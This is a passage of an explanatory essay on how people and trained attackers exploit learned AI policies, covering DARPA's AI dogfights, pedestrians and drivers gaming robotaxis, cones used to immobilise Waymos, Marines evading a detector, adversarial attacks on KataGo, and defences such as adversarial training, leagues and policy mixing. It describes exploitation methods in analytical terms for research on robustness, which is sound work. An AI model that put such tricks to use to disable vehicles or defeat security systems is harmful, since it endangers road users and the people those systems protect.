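In the fifth fight, Banger made a bigger change. According to Sandboxx News' *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*, he stopped meeting Falco head-on and used hard turns to get away from it. He also took the fight down towards the hard deck, the minimum altitude the aircraft had to stay above. Ben Bell, Falco's lead developer, told Aviation Week that Heron's programs had hit the hard deck in almost half of defensive situations in earlier trials, and that Heron had since worked to eliminate the fault. Bell thought Banger was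 trying to exploit it, and was relieved that Falco stayed above the limit.

If Bell is right, this was a deliberate attempt to exploit a known weakness in a frozen policy, and it failed because the developers had already dealt with that weakness. The turns would also have been harder for Banger in a real aircraft, where some would have subjected him to nine times the force of gravity.

The five fights took about ten minutes altogether, so Banger had little time to try anything else. A pilot with a 45% chance of winning each fight would still lose all five about one time in twenty. Banger never scored a hit, which suggests that his chances were much worse than that, but the result is little evidence of what a pilot could do after a month of practice against the same program.

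Bell says Falco is robust because it trained against a league of 102 different programs, but league training did little to protect the Street Fighter agents from dedicated attackers.

Bell also told Sandboxx News that if Falco estimated a 51% chance of a kill as it entered an even head-on pass, it would take the chance. An opponent who could make Falco overestimate its chances would draw it into bad gambles. Learning how to do that would probably take many more than five fights, or a machine attacker with a copy of Falco.

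### Real fighters, few published results

DARPA and the US Air Force moved from simulation to real aircraft with the X-62A, a modified F-16 that carries safety pilots. In September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) says these flights lasted two weeks. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that officials refused to give the win-loss ratio, citing national security.

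The software that flew the aircraft in the AI dogfights changed constantly. Testers could load changes while the aircraft waited to take off, and could switch between versions of the same agent in the air. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, counts over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights. Some fights began head-on and others with one aircraft at a disadvantage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

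This was a sensible way to test an aircraft safely, but a pilot who found a weakness in one fight might meet a different version in the next, from a different starting position. It is not publicly known whether any pilot found one.

The live agents also had to follow safety rules that Falco could ignore. An opponent who knows that a machine won't come closer than a certain distance can plan around that limit, although in these tests the human pilots had to keep their distance too.

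The closest thing to a public result came from Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, who rode in the X-62A in May 2024. He told an audience that the aircraft had tried three versions of the agent in 10 or 12 situations against a pilot with two or three thousand hours of experience. DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall* (2024) quotes him calling it "roughly an even fight." He thought the agent would have done better against a less experienced pilot. His account is a passenger's impression that covers three versions of the agent at once, and he strongly supported the programme, but it suggests that the live agents weren't dominating good pilots as Falco had dominated Banger.

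Saab and the German company Helsing tested an agent called Centaur on a Gripen E fighter in 2025. On its third flight, Centaur faced a crewed Gripen D in simulated combat beyond visual range, where pilots fight with sensors and long-range missiles. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) describes engagements at varied distances, speeds and angles but gives no score. Marcus Wandt, Saab's chief innovation officer and a test pilot, said it was "not a given" that a human would win against such an opponent. Helsing (2025) says Centaur learned through self-play, as KataGo did.

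Fighting at long range gives a human more ways to mislead a machine. Falco always knew exactly where Banger was, but an aircraft that relies on its own sensors can lose its target or misjudge what the target is doing. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an AI agent on the X-62A used a real infrared sensor that year to carry out 27 intercepts over eight flights, with a T-38 jet as the target. Lockheed doesn't mention the T-38's pilot trying to fool the sensor or the agent, so the intercepts show that the system works but not how well it resists an opponent.

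DARPA (2026) plans to test several agents on a group of converted F-16s as it moves to combat beyond visual range, and acknowledges that hard questions remain about whether the agents can be trusted. Saab has also flown its own agents at long range. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* covers those flights, but it too gives no results against a human opponent.

Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reported in September 2026 that AI systems "routinely fly mock dogfights." Military pilots who fly against them repeatedly may have had more practice against learned policies in real machines than anyone in drone racing or tennis. If the testers keep each pilot's results by software version, they could check whether pilots improve against an unchanged version and whether they lose that improvement when the software changes.

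## People who learn the habits of deployed robots

Robotaxis and delivery robots work in the same streets for months, so local people can meet them far more often than most professionals have met Sony's robot Ace. Waymo's robotaxis have covered more than 270 million miles without a driver and add about 4 million a week, according to Stumpf in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. A commuter could try the same manoeuvre on these cars every morning.

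People practise on deployed robots without the controls of a laboratory study. Nobody counts failed attempts on the street, news reports favour tricks that worked, and the company can change the software overnight. An onlooker can't tell whether a driver who cuts in front of a robotaxi is taking advantage of it or would have cut in front of anyone. The evidence can therefore show that people do something, but rarely how often it works or whether they get better at it.

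### Chicken at the crossing

Before robotaxis were common, the urban researcher Adam Millard-Ball predicted that pedestrians would learn to walk out in front of them. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) summarises his model, which a planning journal printed in 2018. He treats crossing the road as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Today, pedestrians usually give way to cars even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision and can't be sure that the driver is sober and paying attention.

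The payoffs below are invented, with the pedestrian's first and the car's second.

| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 1, −1 | −100, −20 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

Let q be the chance that the car keeps going. On average, crossing is worth (1 − q) − 100q to the pedestrian, and waiting is worth −q. Crossing is better only if q is below 1%, so if one driver in fifty isn't looking, the pedestrian should wait.

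If a car always yields, q is zero and the pedestrian's best response is always to cross. The car can't prevent this, because once the pedestrian has stepped out, its payoff is −1 for stopping and −20 for a collision. A crash is bad for both sides, so the game isn't zero-sum and the usual exploitability formula doesn't apply directly.

Millard-Ball adds that the car must have enough room to brake. He hadn't tried the theory when UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* profiled him. He wanted to step in front of a self-driving car but always noticed the cars too late.

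Real robotaxis don't always yield, either. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that the Washington Post's Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past as he tried to use a marked crossing. Fowler stepped out and waited to see what each car would do. A car that passes a hesitant person may still brake for one who keeps walking, so his test doesn't refute Millard-Ball's prediction, though it would make a sensible pedestrian less sure that q is zero.

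### Twenty crossings each

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested the game with 27 people and a small self-driving vehicle. Each person walked across the vehicle's path 20 times. Whenever the two were on course to meet, the vehicle chose randomly between full and half speed every half second. The probabilities came from a game-theoretic model, and nobody could be certain that the vehicle would slow down.

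For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to take very small steps. A passenger could also stop it immediately.

The pedestrians won 57% of the contested encounters, but this figure can't show whether they learned to beat the vehicle. After each crossing, the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer if the pedestrian had won and further away if the pedestrian had lost. Anyone who improved would have faced harder starts, which would have kept their win rate near half. The starting distances might reveal learning, because they would have kept shrinking for people who were improving.

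The passenger, whose job was to make sure nobody got hurt, made three emergency stops. The participants involved all said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and wouldn't have been so aggressive without this protection. They had found the passenger more dependable than the vehicle's policy.

Most participants gave way as they got close, but the model fitted their behaviour best when a collision counted as a loss of only three seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that people may have trusted the passenger to step in, and may have been avoiding the discomfort of a near miss more than a crash. People would presumably take far fewer risks on a street with cars moving at normal speed.

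### What drivers and pedestrians do on real streets

Some drivers say they rely on the cars' caution. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* quotes a driver who goes ahead of Waymos at stop signs when it isn't her turn, because "I know that automatic car is gonna stop."

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for the same attitude in recordings made by Waymo's cars. In about 65 hours of driving, they found 706 cut-ins by human drivers in front of the Waymo and 3,172 in front of other human-driven cars nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of the other cars. But drivers left less than 5 metres in 9.1% of the cut-ins in front of Waymos, compared with 14.4% of the others, so they weren't simply more reckless around the robot.

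Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may deliberately take advantage of a car that will let them in, or they may just feel safer in front of one that brakes reliably.

Relative speed might also explain the difference in gaps. Drivers who cut in front of a Waymo were typically going about 7 kilometres an hour faster than it was, compared with about 4 for those who cut in front of human drivers, and a car that is pulling away needs less room. The difference in gaps remained when the researchers compared only cases in which the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 kilometres an hour, but this doesn't control for how much faster the driver cutting in was going.

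The recordings can't show learning in any case, because they are nine-second clips that don't identify drivers. They also come from a dataset first described in 2021, when few people had much practice with robotaxis. A launch in a new city would be more informative. When Waymo began offering rides in Denver in September 2026, most local drivers had little experience of its cars. If gaps in front of Waymos there shrank month by month while the software and the gaps between human drivers stayed the same, that would be good evidence that drivers were learning the cars' habits.

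Studies conflict on whether pedestrians take more risks around self-driving cars than around human drivers. *Wait or cross?*, a 2026 paper on automated trucks, summarises a survey of 493 people in Australia, who were more willing to make a risky crossing in front of a self-driving car. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) reports the opposite for near-collisions, in which pedestrians gave way to self-driving cars 46% of the time and to human drivers 37% of the time. Neither result is strong evidence of how people behave on the street, because the survey measured intentions and a computer model generated the near-collisions.

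For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), researchers walked alongside delivery robots in Seoul and found that people consistently had to make room because the robots rarely moved aside first. In the game of chicken, a player who never swerves usually gets to go first, even if the only reason is that it is bad at steering around people. Pedestrians in Seoul seem to have adjusted to the robots' habits without gaining anything from them.

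### Cones, eggs and shopping malls

Other people want to stop the robot altogether. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The trick needed no technical knowledge, and news coverage quickly spread it.

*Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who has gone much further. He blocks Waymos with his own car and with cones, then throws eggs at them. Stumpf reports that police attribute around 30 incidents since September to him, including seven in October. Waymo put the cost at roughly $2,000. The district attorney's office didn't think he had committed a crime, because there was no damage, so he could continue at little risk.

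This method seems to have kept working for about three months. Its success rate is unknown, because reports of eggings wouldn't include the times the car got away. A human driver might also have been stuck behind his car at first, but could have got out and moved the cones.

In a 2015 study by Brščić and colleagues, children in a Japanese shopping mall repeatedly blocked a social robot's path and sometimes kicked or punched it. Interviews with 23 children who had mistreated such a robot found that most were curious about its reactions or enjoyed what they were doing. Blocking a robot to see what happens is a good way to learn its habits. Brščić and colleagues had the robot move away from likely trouble and towards adults. Moving away tends to reduce abuse, but the robot can't do its job while it retreats.

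### A more assertive Waymo

Caution that strangers can exploit also slows passengers down. Participants in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) found robotaxis too cautious. They complained that all the yielding led to frequent hard braking, and one said that nobody in a hurry would choose such a car.

Waymo has since made its cars less deferential. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that the cars used to let other drivers go first at stop signs, but had begun to bend traffic laws and get impatient with pedestrians. In an extract on the website Human Progress, Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, says that the company wants its cars to be "confidently assertive" and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. He says Waymo needed the change to expand in San Francisco. His reasons concern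 traffic in general, so the change may not be a response to people who exploit the cars.

The evidence that more assertive driving reduced delays is mostly anecdotal. One regular passenger, who had once spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car, told Bindley's newspaper that she now happily takes Waymos downtown. The effect on safety is no clearer. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, reports Waymo's figures showing that its cars are much less likely than human drivers to cause serious-injury crashes. She also describes a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists and disruption to emergency services. Neither the figures nor the investigation isolates the effect of more assertive driving, which would require crash and delay data for the same streets before and after the software changed.

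The change could also surprise people who have learned the old habits. The Austin driver's method depends on the Waymo waiting. If a newer version goes when its turn comes, she may pull out in front of a moving car and have to rely on its emergency braking. Once enough drivers have had that experience, they may stop trying, but the weeks until then could be more dangerous than the time before the change or after drivers adjust.

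### A chosen rule or a mistake

A pedestrian who makes a robotaxi stop and a Go player who captures KataGo's ring of stones are both using what they know about a machine's habits. But the robotaxi correctly detects a person in the road and stops, as its designers intend, whatever that person's motives are. KataGo misjudged its position, so exploiting a deployed robot resembles the Go result only if the robot also misjudges its situation.

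One way to tell a deliberate rule from a mistake is to ask whether the designers would still have wanted the machine to act as it did if they had foreseen the situation. They would want a self-driving car to stop for a jaywalker and to brake when someone cuts in, even rudely.

Cones are a harder case. Waymo's designers presumably want its cars to stay out of coned-off areas, but not to sit still while a man throws eggs at them. According to Tangermann, cones work because the cars treat them as marking a no-go area and because cones can block the cameras. If the car is obeying the cone, it has recognised the object correctly and applied a sensible rule in a situation the rule wasn't written for. If it can't see, stopping is probably still the right choice. Either way, the trick exploits the car's caution rather than a hidden error of judgement.

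Correcting a mistake also has fewer drawbacks than relaxing a rule. KataGo would be a better Go player if it judged rings correctly. Waymo could make its cars harder to exploit by having them brake less readily for people, but this would endanger anyone who stepped into the road by accident, because the cars can't distinguish them from people who do it on purpose.

### Marines in a cardboard box

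*Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (Hauptman, 2023) retells the most famous story of people finding a real mistake without help, which comes from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*. DARPA's Squad X programme had developed a system to detect people, and according to Business Insider, the team spent six days training it with Marines. The Marines then needed only a day to work out how to get past it. Some used simple disguises, such as a cardboard box or a tree, and others moved in ways that people normally don't. Scharre quotes Phil Root, a DARPA official, who said the system detected none of the eight Marines.

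Nobody had designed the system to ignore people in boxes. It probably made this error because its training data mostly showed people walking normally. Like the cyclic attack in Go, the Marines' solution was a general idea, and one Marine could explain it to another in a sentence.

The story is limited evidence because it is an anecdote about a perception system, which only had to recognise people, not control a body or respond to an opponent's moves. The detector was hardly superhuman, since a human guard would probably notice a cardboard box moving towards him. If the Marines who tested the system had also helped to train it, they knew more about it than a stranger would.

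### What people find without help

People with no technical training readily discover a robot's habits when they are visible and easy to test. The Austin driver learns within a couple of seconds whether a Waymo will wait, and she doesn't need precise timing. Often people have little to discover, because robotaxi companies advertise how careful their cars are and news reports describe the tricks that stop them.

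There is much less evidence that people find hidden mistakes in deployed robots. The Marines found some in a detector, but none of the robotaxi cases clearly involves a hidden mistake. People also have less reason to look for them on the street than in a game. A player who fools a Go program wins, while a pedestrian who made a robotaxi fail to see him could be run over.

The shortage of reports is therefore weak evidence that such mistakes are rare or hard to find. A driver might come across one by chance and take it for an ordinary near miss. Robotaxi companies are in a better position to check, because they could search their recordings for an unusual error that recurs around the same vehicle, which would suggest that its driver had learned how to cause it.

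## Defences and how far they have worked

Developers can usually train a policy to resist an attack they know about, but making it resist new attacks is much harder. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in Go, where they trained new attackers against KataGo after each repair. Tests on real robots are rarer and less demanding.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is further training against attackers that beat the policy. Ideally, it would find the policy π that achieves

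max over π of ( min over a of U(π, a) )

where U(π, a) is the policy's average score against attacker a. The inner part is π's score against its most damaging opponent, and the outer part picks the policy whose worst score is highest. In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy that achieved this exactly would have an exploitability of zero.

Nobody can find the most damaging opponent in a large game, so developers train attackers and the policy in turn. They freeze the policy and train an attacker against it. Then they freeze the attacker and train the policy against it, mixing in ordinary games so that the policy keeps its general skill. They repeat this with new attackers. A fair test of the finished policy still requires training another attacker against it.

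The simulated humanoids failed this test in 2019, when a new attacker tripped up the retrained runner. This was arguably some progress, since tripping is at least a recognisable way to stop a runner. The runner was never very good, though, so it may have failed because it was clumsy rather than because the defence was flawed, an explanation that doesn't work for KataGo.

### Three defences in Go

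Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They chose Go because it should be an easy game to defend. The best programs are far stronger than people, an attacker can make only legal moves, and nothing in the game forces a program to play worse to be safer. They also had a clear first attack to defend against, the cyclic attack, in which the attacker captures a ring of the program's stones. A novice can learn to stop it by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

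KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already started the simplest defence, training the program on positions that cause it trouble. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began from hand-written positions based on the attack. This share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other versions of the attack.

In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues repeated the cycle of attack and defence for nine rounds, starting from the KataGo network that had lost to the original attack. In each round, the program played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It soon won more than 95% of its games against that attacker at 256 visits (positions searched) per move. It also kept beating the earlier attackers, probably because its training data still included games against them.

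The third defence was a new program built on a vision transformer. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so it might avoid the double counting that Wu suspected in KataGo's convolutional network. The new program won two of three games against professionals. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, rates it just below superhuman strength at 32,768 visits.

Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against the defended programs. The last column of the table compares the total computing used to train each attacker, including the earlier attackers it was developed from, with the computing used to train the program it attacked.

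| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker wins | Attacker's share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 / 65,536 | 65% / 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 4,096 / 65,536 | 75% / 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, last attacker in the loop | 4,096 / 65,536 | 59% / 42% | 26% |
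| After nine rounds | Cyclic, leaves many stones open to capture | 512 / 4,096 | 81% / 4% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, begins by passing | 512 / 4,096 | 91% / 5% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The attacker used a lot of computing compared with the transformer only because the transformer had very little training. Most of the attacker's computing had gone into the original attack on KataGo, and adapting it to the transformer took less than training the transformer did. Even without adaptation, the original attacker won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the vulnerability comes more from self-play than from the convolutional design.

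### What the repairs achieved

The repairs worked well against attacks the programs had trained on. The December 2023 network never lost to the original attacker. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the two attacks that had beaten this network. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits.

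In the gift attack, a new kind of trick, KataGo needlessly offers two stones and then needs to capture one back. The rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so the attacker can revive a group that had seemed dead. The attack worked even though KataGo had trained with this rule and its network received an input marking the forbidden moves. It became much less effective when KataGo searched more deeply.

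Cyclic attacks remained more effective against deep search. After the February repair, Tseng and colleagues trained an older cyclic attacker for the equivalent of another 293 days on one V100 graphics processor. It learned to build a larger, longer ring and beat the May network. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training.

This attacker also won 35% of its games against the December network at 65,536 visits. The earlier attacker won only 27%, despite more than three times as much additional training. Part of KataGo's apparent resistance was therefore due to the earlier attacker's weakness.

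The same problem affects the results after nine rounds. The loop's last attacker won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits, so the program still had a serious weakness at that depth. The two attackers trained outside the loop won only 4% and 5% at 4,096 visits, which on its own would suggest real protection. A lack of progress also doesn't prove that an attacker has reached its limit. The original cyclic attacker improved little for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a plan that worked against deep search.

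The nine rounds also seem to have made the program weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits each, the network that Tseng and colleagues had started from won 66% of its games against the hardened version, a difference of about 115 points on a chess-style rating scale. However, they had also simplified KataGo's usual training, for example by leaving out handicap games and using only one set of rules. They could have measured how much the defence itself weakened the program by training a third version with the same simplifications but no attackers.

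Tseng and colleagues suggest a stricter standard for a program's safety. A program fails if it is about to lose a game that a person of ordinary skill could reliably save by taking over at moments chosen by an observer who knows the attack. None of the defended programs passed, because even amateurs can make the right move against these attacks almost every time. A human expert also carried out several of the attacks by hand, so the defences hadn't made them too difficult for people.

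### KataGo up to 2026

Progress on KataGo has continued, but the underlying problem remains. Soon after the first repair, Wu, posting as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, wrote that most of the improvement was in positions close to the capture. He judged the network "still quite exploitable" by a player who made the loss inevitable long before the capture. The network would need further rounds of training to learn to recognise the danger at earlier moves.

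In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he considers the research problem unsolved. Rings of stones differ in size, liberties and surrounding groups, in far too many combinations to write out by hand. The network seems to need examples of nearly every variation, whereas a person can often understand the idea after a few.

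KataGo has changed a good deal since Tseng and colleagues attacked it. KataGo's update log announces a strong new large network in April 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that KataGo has since released transformer networks that misread complicated fights less often. Neither source gives results against trained attackers. The newer networks may be much harder to exploit, since they are stronger and KataGo has been trained on rings for years. But the earlier transformer's losses are a good reason not to assume the new design has solved the problem.

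### Leagues and growing pools of opponents

Adversarial training usually produces one attacker at a time. DeepMind's league for AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, trained many opponents at once. The main agents learned to beat the whole league, including frozen copies of past players, and practised most against opponents that often beat them. Main exploiters were trained only to find weaknesses in the current main agents, while league exploiters were trained to find strategies that the league as a whole handled badly. Exploiters didn't need to be good all-round players. Once one had found a weakness, a frozen copy of it stayed in the league for the main agents to practise against.

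Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) build a pool of policies more systematically. At each step, the method plays the policies against one another and records the average scores. It uses these scores to calculate an equilibrium mixture, as if the policies were moves in a small game, then trains a best response to that mixture and adds it to the pool.

In rock-paper-scissors, a pool might start with only rock. The best response is paper. With rock and paper in the pool, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, so the next best response is scissors. With all three, the equilibrium is one third of each, and no response gains anything. Simple self-play would have gone back to rock after scissors, but PSRO stops because it keeps the old moves and accounts for all of them.

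This works perfectly when each best response is exact. In a large game, training finds only an approximate best response, and if training misses a weakness, the pool never gains an opponent that exploits that weakness. In Street Fighter, new attackers still won roughly nine games in ten against agents trained with a league or PSRO.

Finding good responses also takes a lot of computing. Training a pool of 100 attackers from scratch, each with as much computing as the first cyclic attacker, would take at least ten times as much as training KataGo. Starting each attacker from an earlier one takes much less, but the attackers tend to resemble one another. All nine in Tseng and colleagues' loop used rings. The researchers still think PSRO might discover such strategies and train the system to resist them, and they recommend looking for ways to produce varied attackers with less computing.

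A robot may also cope with a difficult opponent and a difficult surface separately but fail when it meets both. MAESTRO, a method in Samvelyan's thesis, chooses the opponent and the setting together. For each past opponent, it keeps a list of settings in which the learner has high regret, meaning that the learner scores well below what it could have. In laser tag and simulated car racing, the opponent and the setting that each had the highest average regret didn't always make the hardest pair. MAESTRO's agents did well against agents trained by other methods, but such matches mainly test general strength.

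Population training has been used on real machines, such as the racing drones that learned to block and yield by training against a changing set of opponents. To test how exploitable these drones are, a pilot or a trained attacker would need to race the same one repeatedly and look for its weaknesses.

### Attackers that sabotage a shared goal

Adversarial training fails when the two sides share some goals. For example, a robot and a partner carrying a table round a pillar might score 1 if they choose the same side, 0 if they choose different sides, and −1 if the partner drops the table.

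| | Partner goes left | Partner goes right | Partner drops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot goes left | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Robot goes right | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, use a small game to explain a problem they call self-sabotage. In the game, an attacker can drop a table, and the robot then scores −1 whatever it does. An attacker rewarded for lowering the robot's score will always drop the table, so the robot learns nothing.

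They solve it by requiring the attacker to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one policy the robot might have. Dropping the table is never a best response, but going right is the best response to a robot that also goes right. Against a robot that always goes left, the rational attacker goes right, and the robot learns that always going left is a weakness. It ends up choosing each side half the time, which guarantees an average of 0.5 with any rational partner.

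Rational policy gradient enforces this rule through a second agent called a manipulator. The attacker never trains to harm the victim. It trains only to raise its own score in a separate copy of the game, where its partner is the manipulator. If θ stands for the attacker's parameters, m for the manipulator's and U for the attacker's score in this copy, one learning step is

θ′ = θ + α∇U(θ, m)

where ∇U is the direction that raises the score fastest and α is the size of the step. The manipulator then adjusts m so that the attacker, after taking this step, does more harm to the victim in the original game. In effect, it teaches the attacker sensible habits that happen to cause the victim trouble. The developers discard the manipulators after training.

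Lauffer and colleagues report that the method prevented self-sabotage and outperformed earlier methods in several simulated cooperative games. In a purely competitive game such as table tennis, hurting the opponent is already rational, so the method reduces to ordinary adversarial training.

This defence could be more useful for robots that share streets or workplaces with people, since nobody there wants a collision. Its rationality rule would still leave out some people, such as the man in Denver who blocks robotaxis and throws eggs at them. He gains nothing that a traffic model would normally count as a reward, so developers would have to include his motives in the model or prepare for him separately.

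### Robust training for real robots

Developers often prepare robots for the real world by randomising the simulator's physics. They vary the friction of the floor, the robot's weight, the strength of its motors and the delay before commands take effect, so the policy has to work across the range. They may also push the robot at random. This teaches the policy to do well on average, which may not protect it against an opponent who looks for the situations it handles worst.

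Random disturbances are a poor way to find rare failures. Suppose a robot falls only after five pushes in a row, each from a specific one of eight directions. Random pushes would produce that sequence about once in 32,768 tries. A trained attacker can find it much sooner if it earns some reward for tilting the robot, because it can improve the sequence one push at a time. This may be why random pushes never knocked over a simulated robot running one of the controllers that Shi and colleagues attacked, while learned pushes of similar strength did so every time.

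Developers can train a robot against learned disturbances. Shi and colleagues retrained a walking robot this way, and it stayed on its feet under a learned attack. This is encouraging evidence that adversarial training can carry over to a physical machine. A harder test would be to train a new attacker against the retrained controller and try that attack on the real robot.

An attacker trained in simulation can exploit only what the simulator contains. Randomising friction helps if the real floor is more slippery than the developers guessed, but no change of settings will produce a spinning ball in a simulator that doesn't model spin. When fast smashes dropped too soon in Sony's simulator, an attacker trained there could have exploited the simulated smash, but not the real one.

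Training can also leave out other people and vehicles. In a few experiments, Peng and colleagues tried existing defences against their bystander attack, and none stopped it.

Data from real matches, which DeepMind and Sony used for their table tennis robots, can fill only some of these gaps. Preparing a robot for too many conditions may also make it play worse. For example, a robot that must stay upright on any floor and under any push may learn to move slowly, which would make it easier to beat at most sports.

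### Mixing policies during play

A developer can also make a policy's weaknesses harder to exploit without removing them. Suppose a table tennis robot has two policies, A and B. One serve wins the opponent 80% of points against A and 40% against B, and another serve does the reverse. A player who always faces A can win 80% of points on serve. If the robot instead picks A or B at random with equal probability before every point, either serve wins 60% of points on average.

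The robot has to keep its choice of policy hidden. If it used one policy for a whole game, the player could identify it and win nearly 80% again. Mixing also does not remove any weakness that the policies share.

If B is worse than A in ordinary play, a robot that uses B half the time loses points against everyone who doesn't know the exploit. Ace mixed its shots and serves in official matches, so the method is practical on a real robot. But Sony hasn't published a comparison in which the same players spent a long time studying a fixed version and a mixed one.

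### Adapting to the opponent and being misled

An adaptive robot can stop losing to the same shot, but an opponent can also mislead it. Suppose a robot waits for each serve either close to the table or further back. The server wins 40% of points when the robot is in the right place for the serve and 70% when it is not. The robot waits in the place that would have been right for most of the last ten serves. If there are no earlier serves, or the two places are tied, it chooses at random, and the server wins 55% of points.

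A player starts with ten short serves. The robot has no information before the first, but it waits in the right place for the other nine, so the player wins about 1.35 fewer points than if they had won 55% of points throughout. The player then switches to long serves. The robot still positions itself for short serves on the next five, and the player gains 0.75 points.

Sacrificing points to mislead the robot can be worthwhile because points in table tennis aren't equally important. Losing a game 11–3 is no worse than losing it 11–9, so a player who is far behind can use the rest of the game to mislead the robot and benefit at the start of the next. A player who knew the robot's rule exactly wouldn't need this preparation and could serve to whichever place the robot expected less.

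Remembering more serves makes the robot harder to mislead but slower to learn. With a memory of 40 serves, the player would lose 5.85 points setting up the false pattern and then gain 3 from it. But if the player had served short 40 times without meaning to mislead the robot, then found that long serves worked better, the robot would take 20 long serves to adjust, about two games' worth.

A robot that chose its position at random every time would concede 55% and couldn't be misled, but it couldn't take advantage of someone who always served short. A cautious compromise is to start with this safe mixture of positions and risk only the points already gained from the opponent's mistakes. This requires knowing a safe mixture, which is easy in this example but not in real table tennis.

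DeepMind's table tennis robot changed which skills it favoured during a match, and Ace made more use of the serves that had been winning points. In principle, an opponent could deliberately lose a few points to a weak serve so that Ace would use it more. Published reports of the matches don't mention anyone trying this, and most players had far too little time to learn how the robots adapted.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defender could also keep learning while an attacker searches for an exploit. The attacker would then no longer be practising against a frozen policy. But the defender would be learning from games the attacker controlled, so the attacker could mislead it in the same way.

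### Is frequent repair enough?

The best argument for relying on repair is that fixing a known attack takes relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds in Go, training the defender took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Repairs may also get faster with practice. When Wu added the first cyclic positions to KataGo's training, the original attacker's win rate took several hundred million training steps to fall sharply, but the repair of February 2024 worked more quickly.

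An opponent without a copy of the robot has to search for weaknesses in real time, which gives developers a further advantage. Developers who record every match and retrain often may remove a weakness before anyone learns to exploit it reliably. This seems to have happened with the magic wand trick in Dota 2 and with Falco's habit of hitting the minimum altitude.

The usual objection is that fixing one weakness just creates another. In the discussion of an article by Gleave and colleagues, one commenter compared training KataGo against rings to squeezing a balloon, which only moves the bulge. *Position* (2025) describes a similar cycle in other areas of machine learning, in which adversarial training stopped simple one-step attacks, researchers developed multi-step attacks, a new defence countered those, and others broke that defence.

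KataGo seems to have had many weaknesses from the start, and each repair fixes some of them, so the balloon comparison is partly wrong. After Tseng and colleagues reported the gift attack, Wu checked older networks and found that they misjudged the same positions, so the repairs hadn't created this weakness. The cyclic attacker of late 2023 also built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, unlike the original attacker, which suggests that fewer versions of the attack still worked.

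Frequent updates help much less if the developers don't know what to fix. That attacker kept working against new KataGo networks, even as they improved overall, until Wu added its positions to the training data. Similarly, a player who kept an exploit secret might be able to use it against a robot through many software updates.

Developers also fix a weakness only after it has caused at least one loss, unless they find it themselves. Sony can treat a lost table tennis match as training data. A first failure in a fighter aircraft or a robotaxi is more serious, so the makers need to hire attackers and give them enough time to find the attacks that a determined person could learn.
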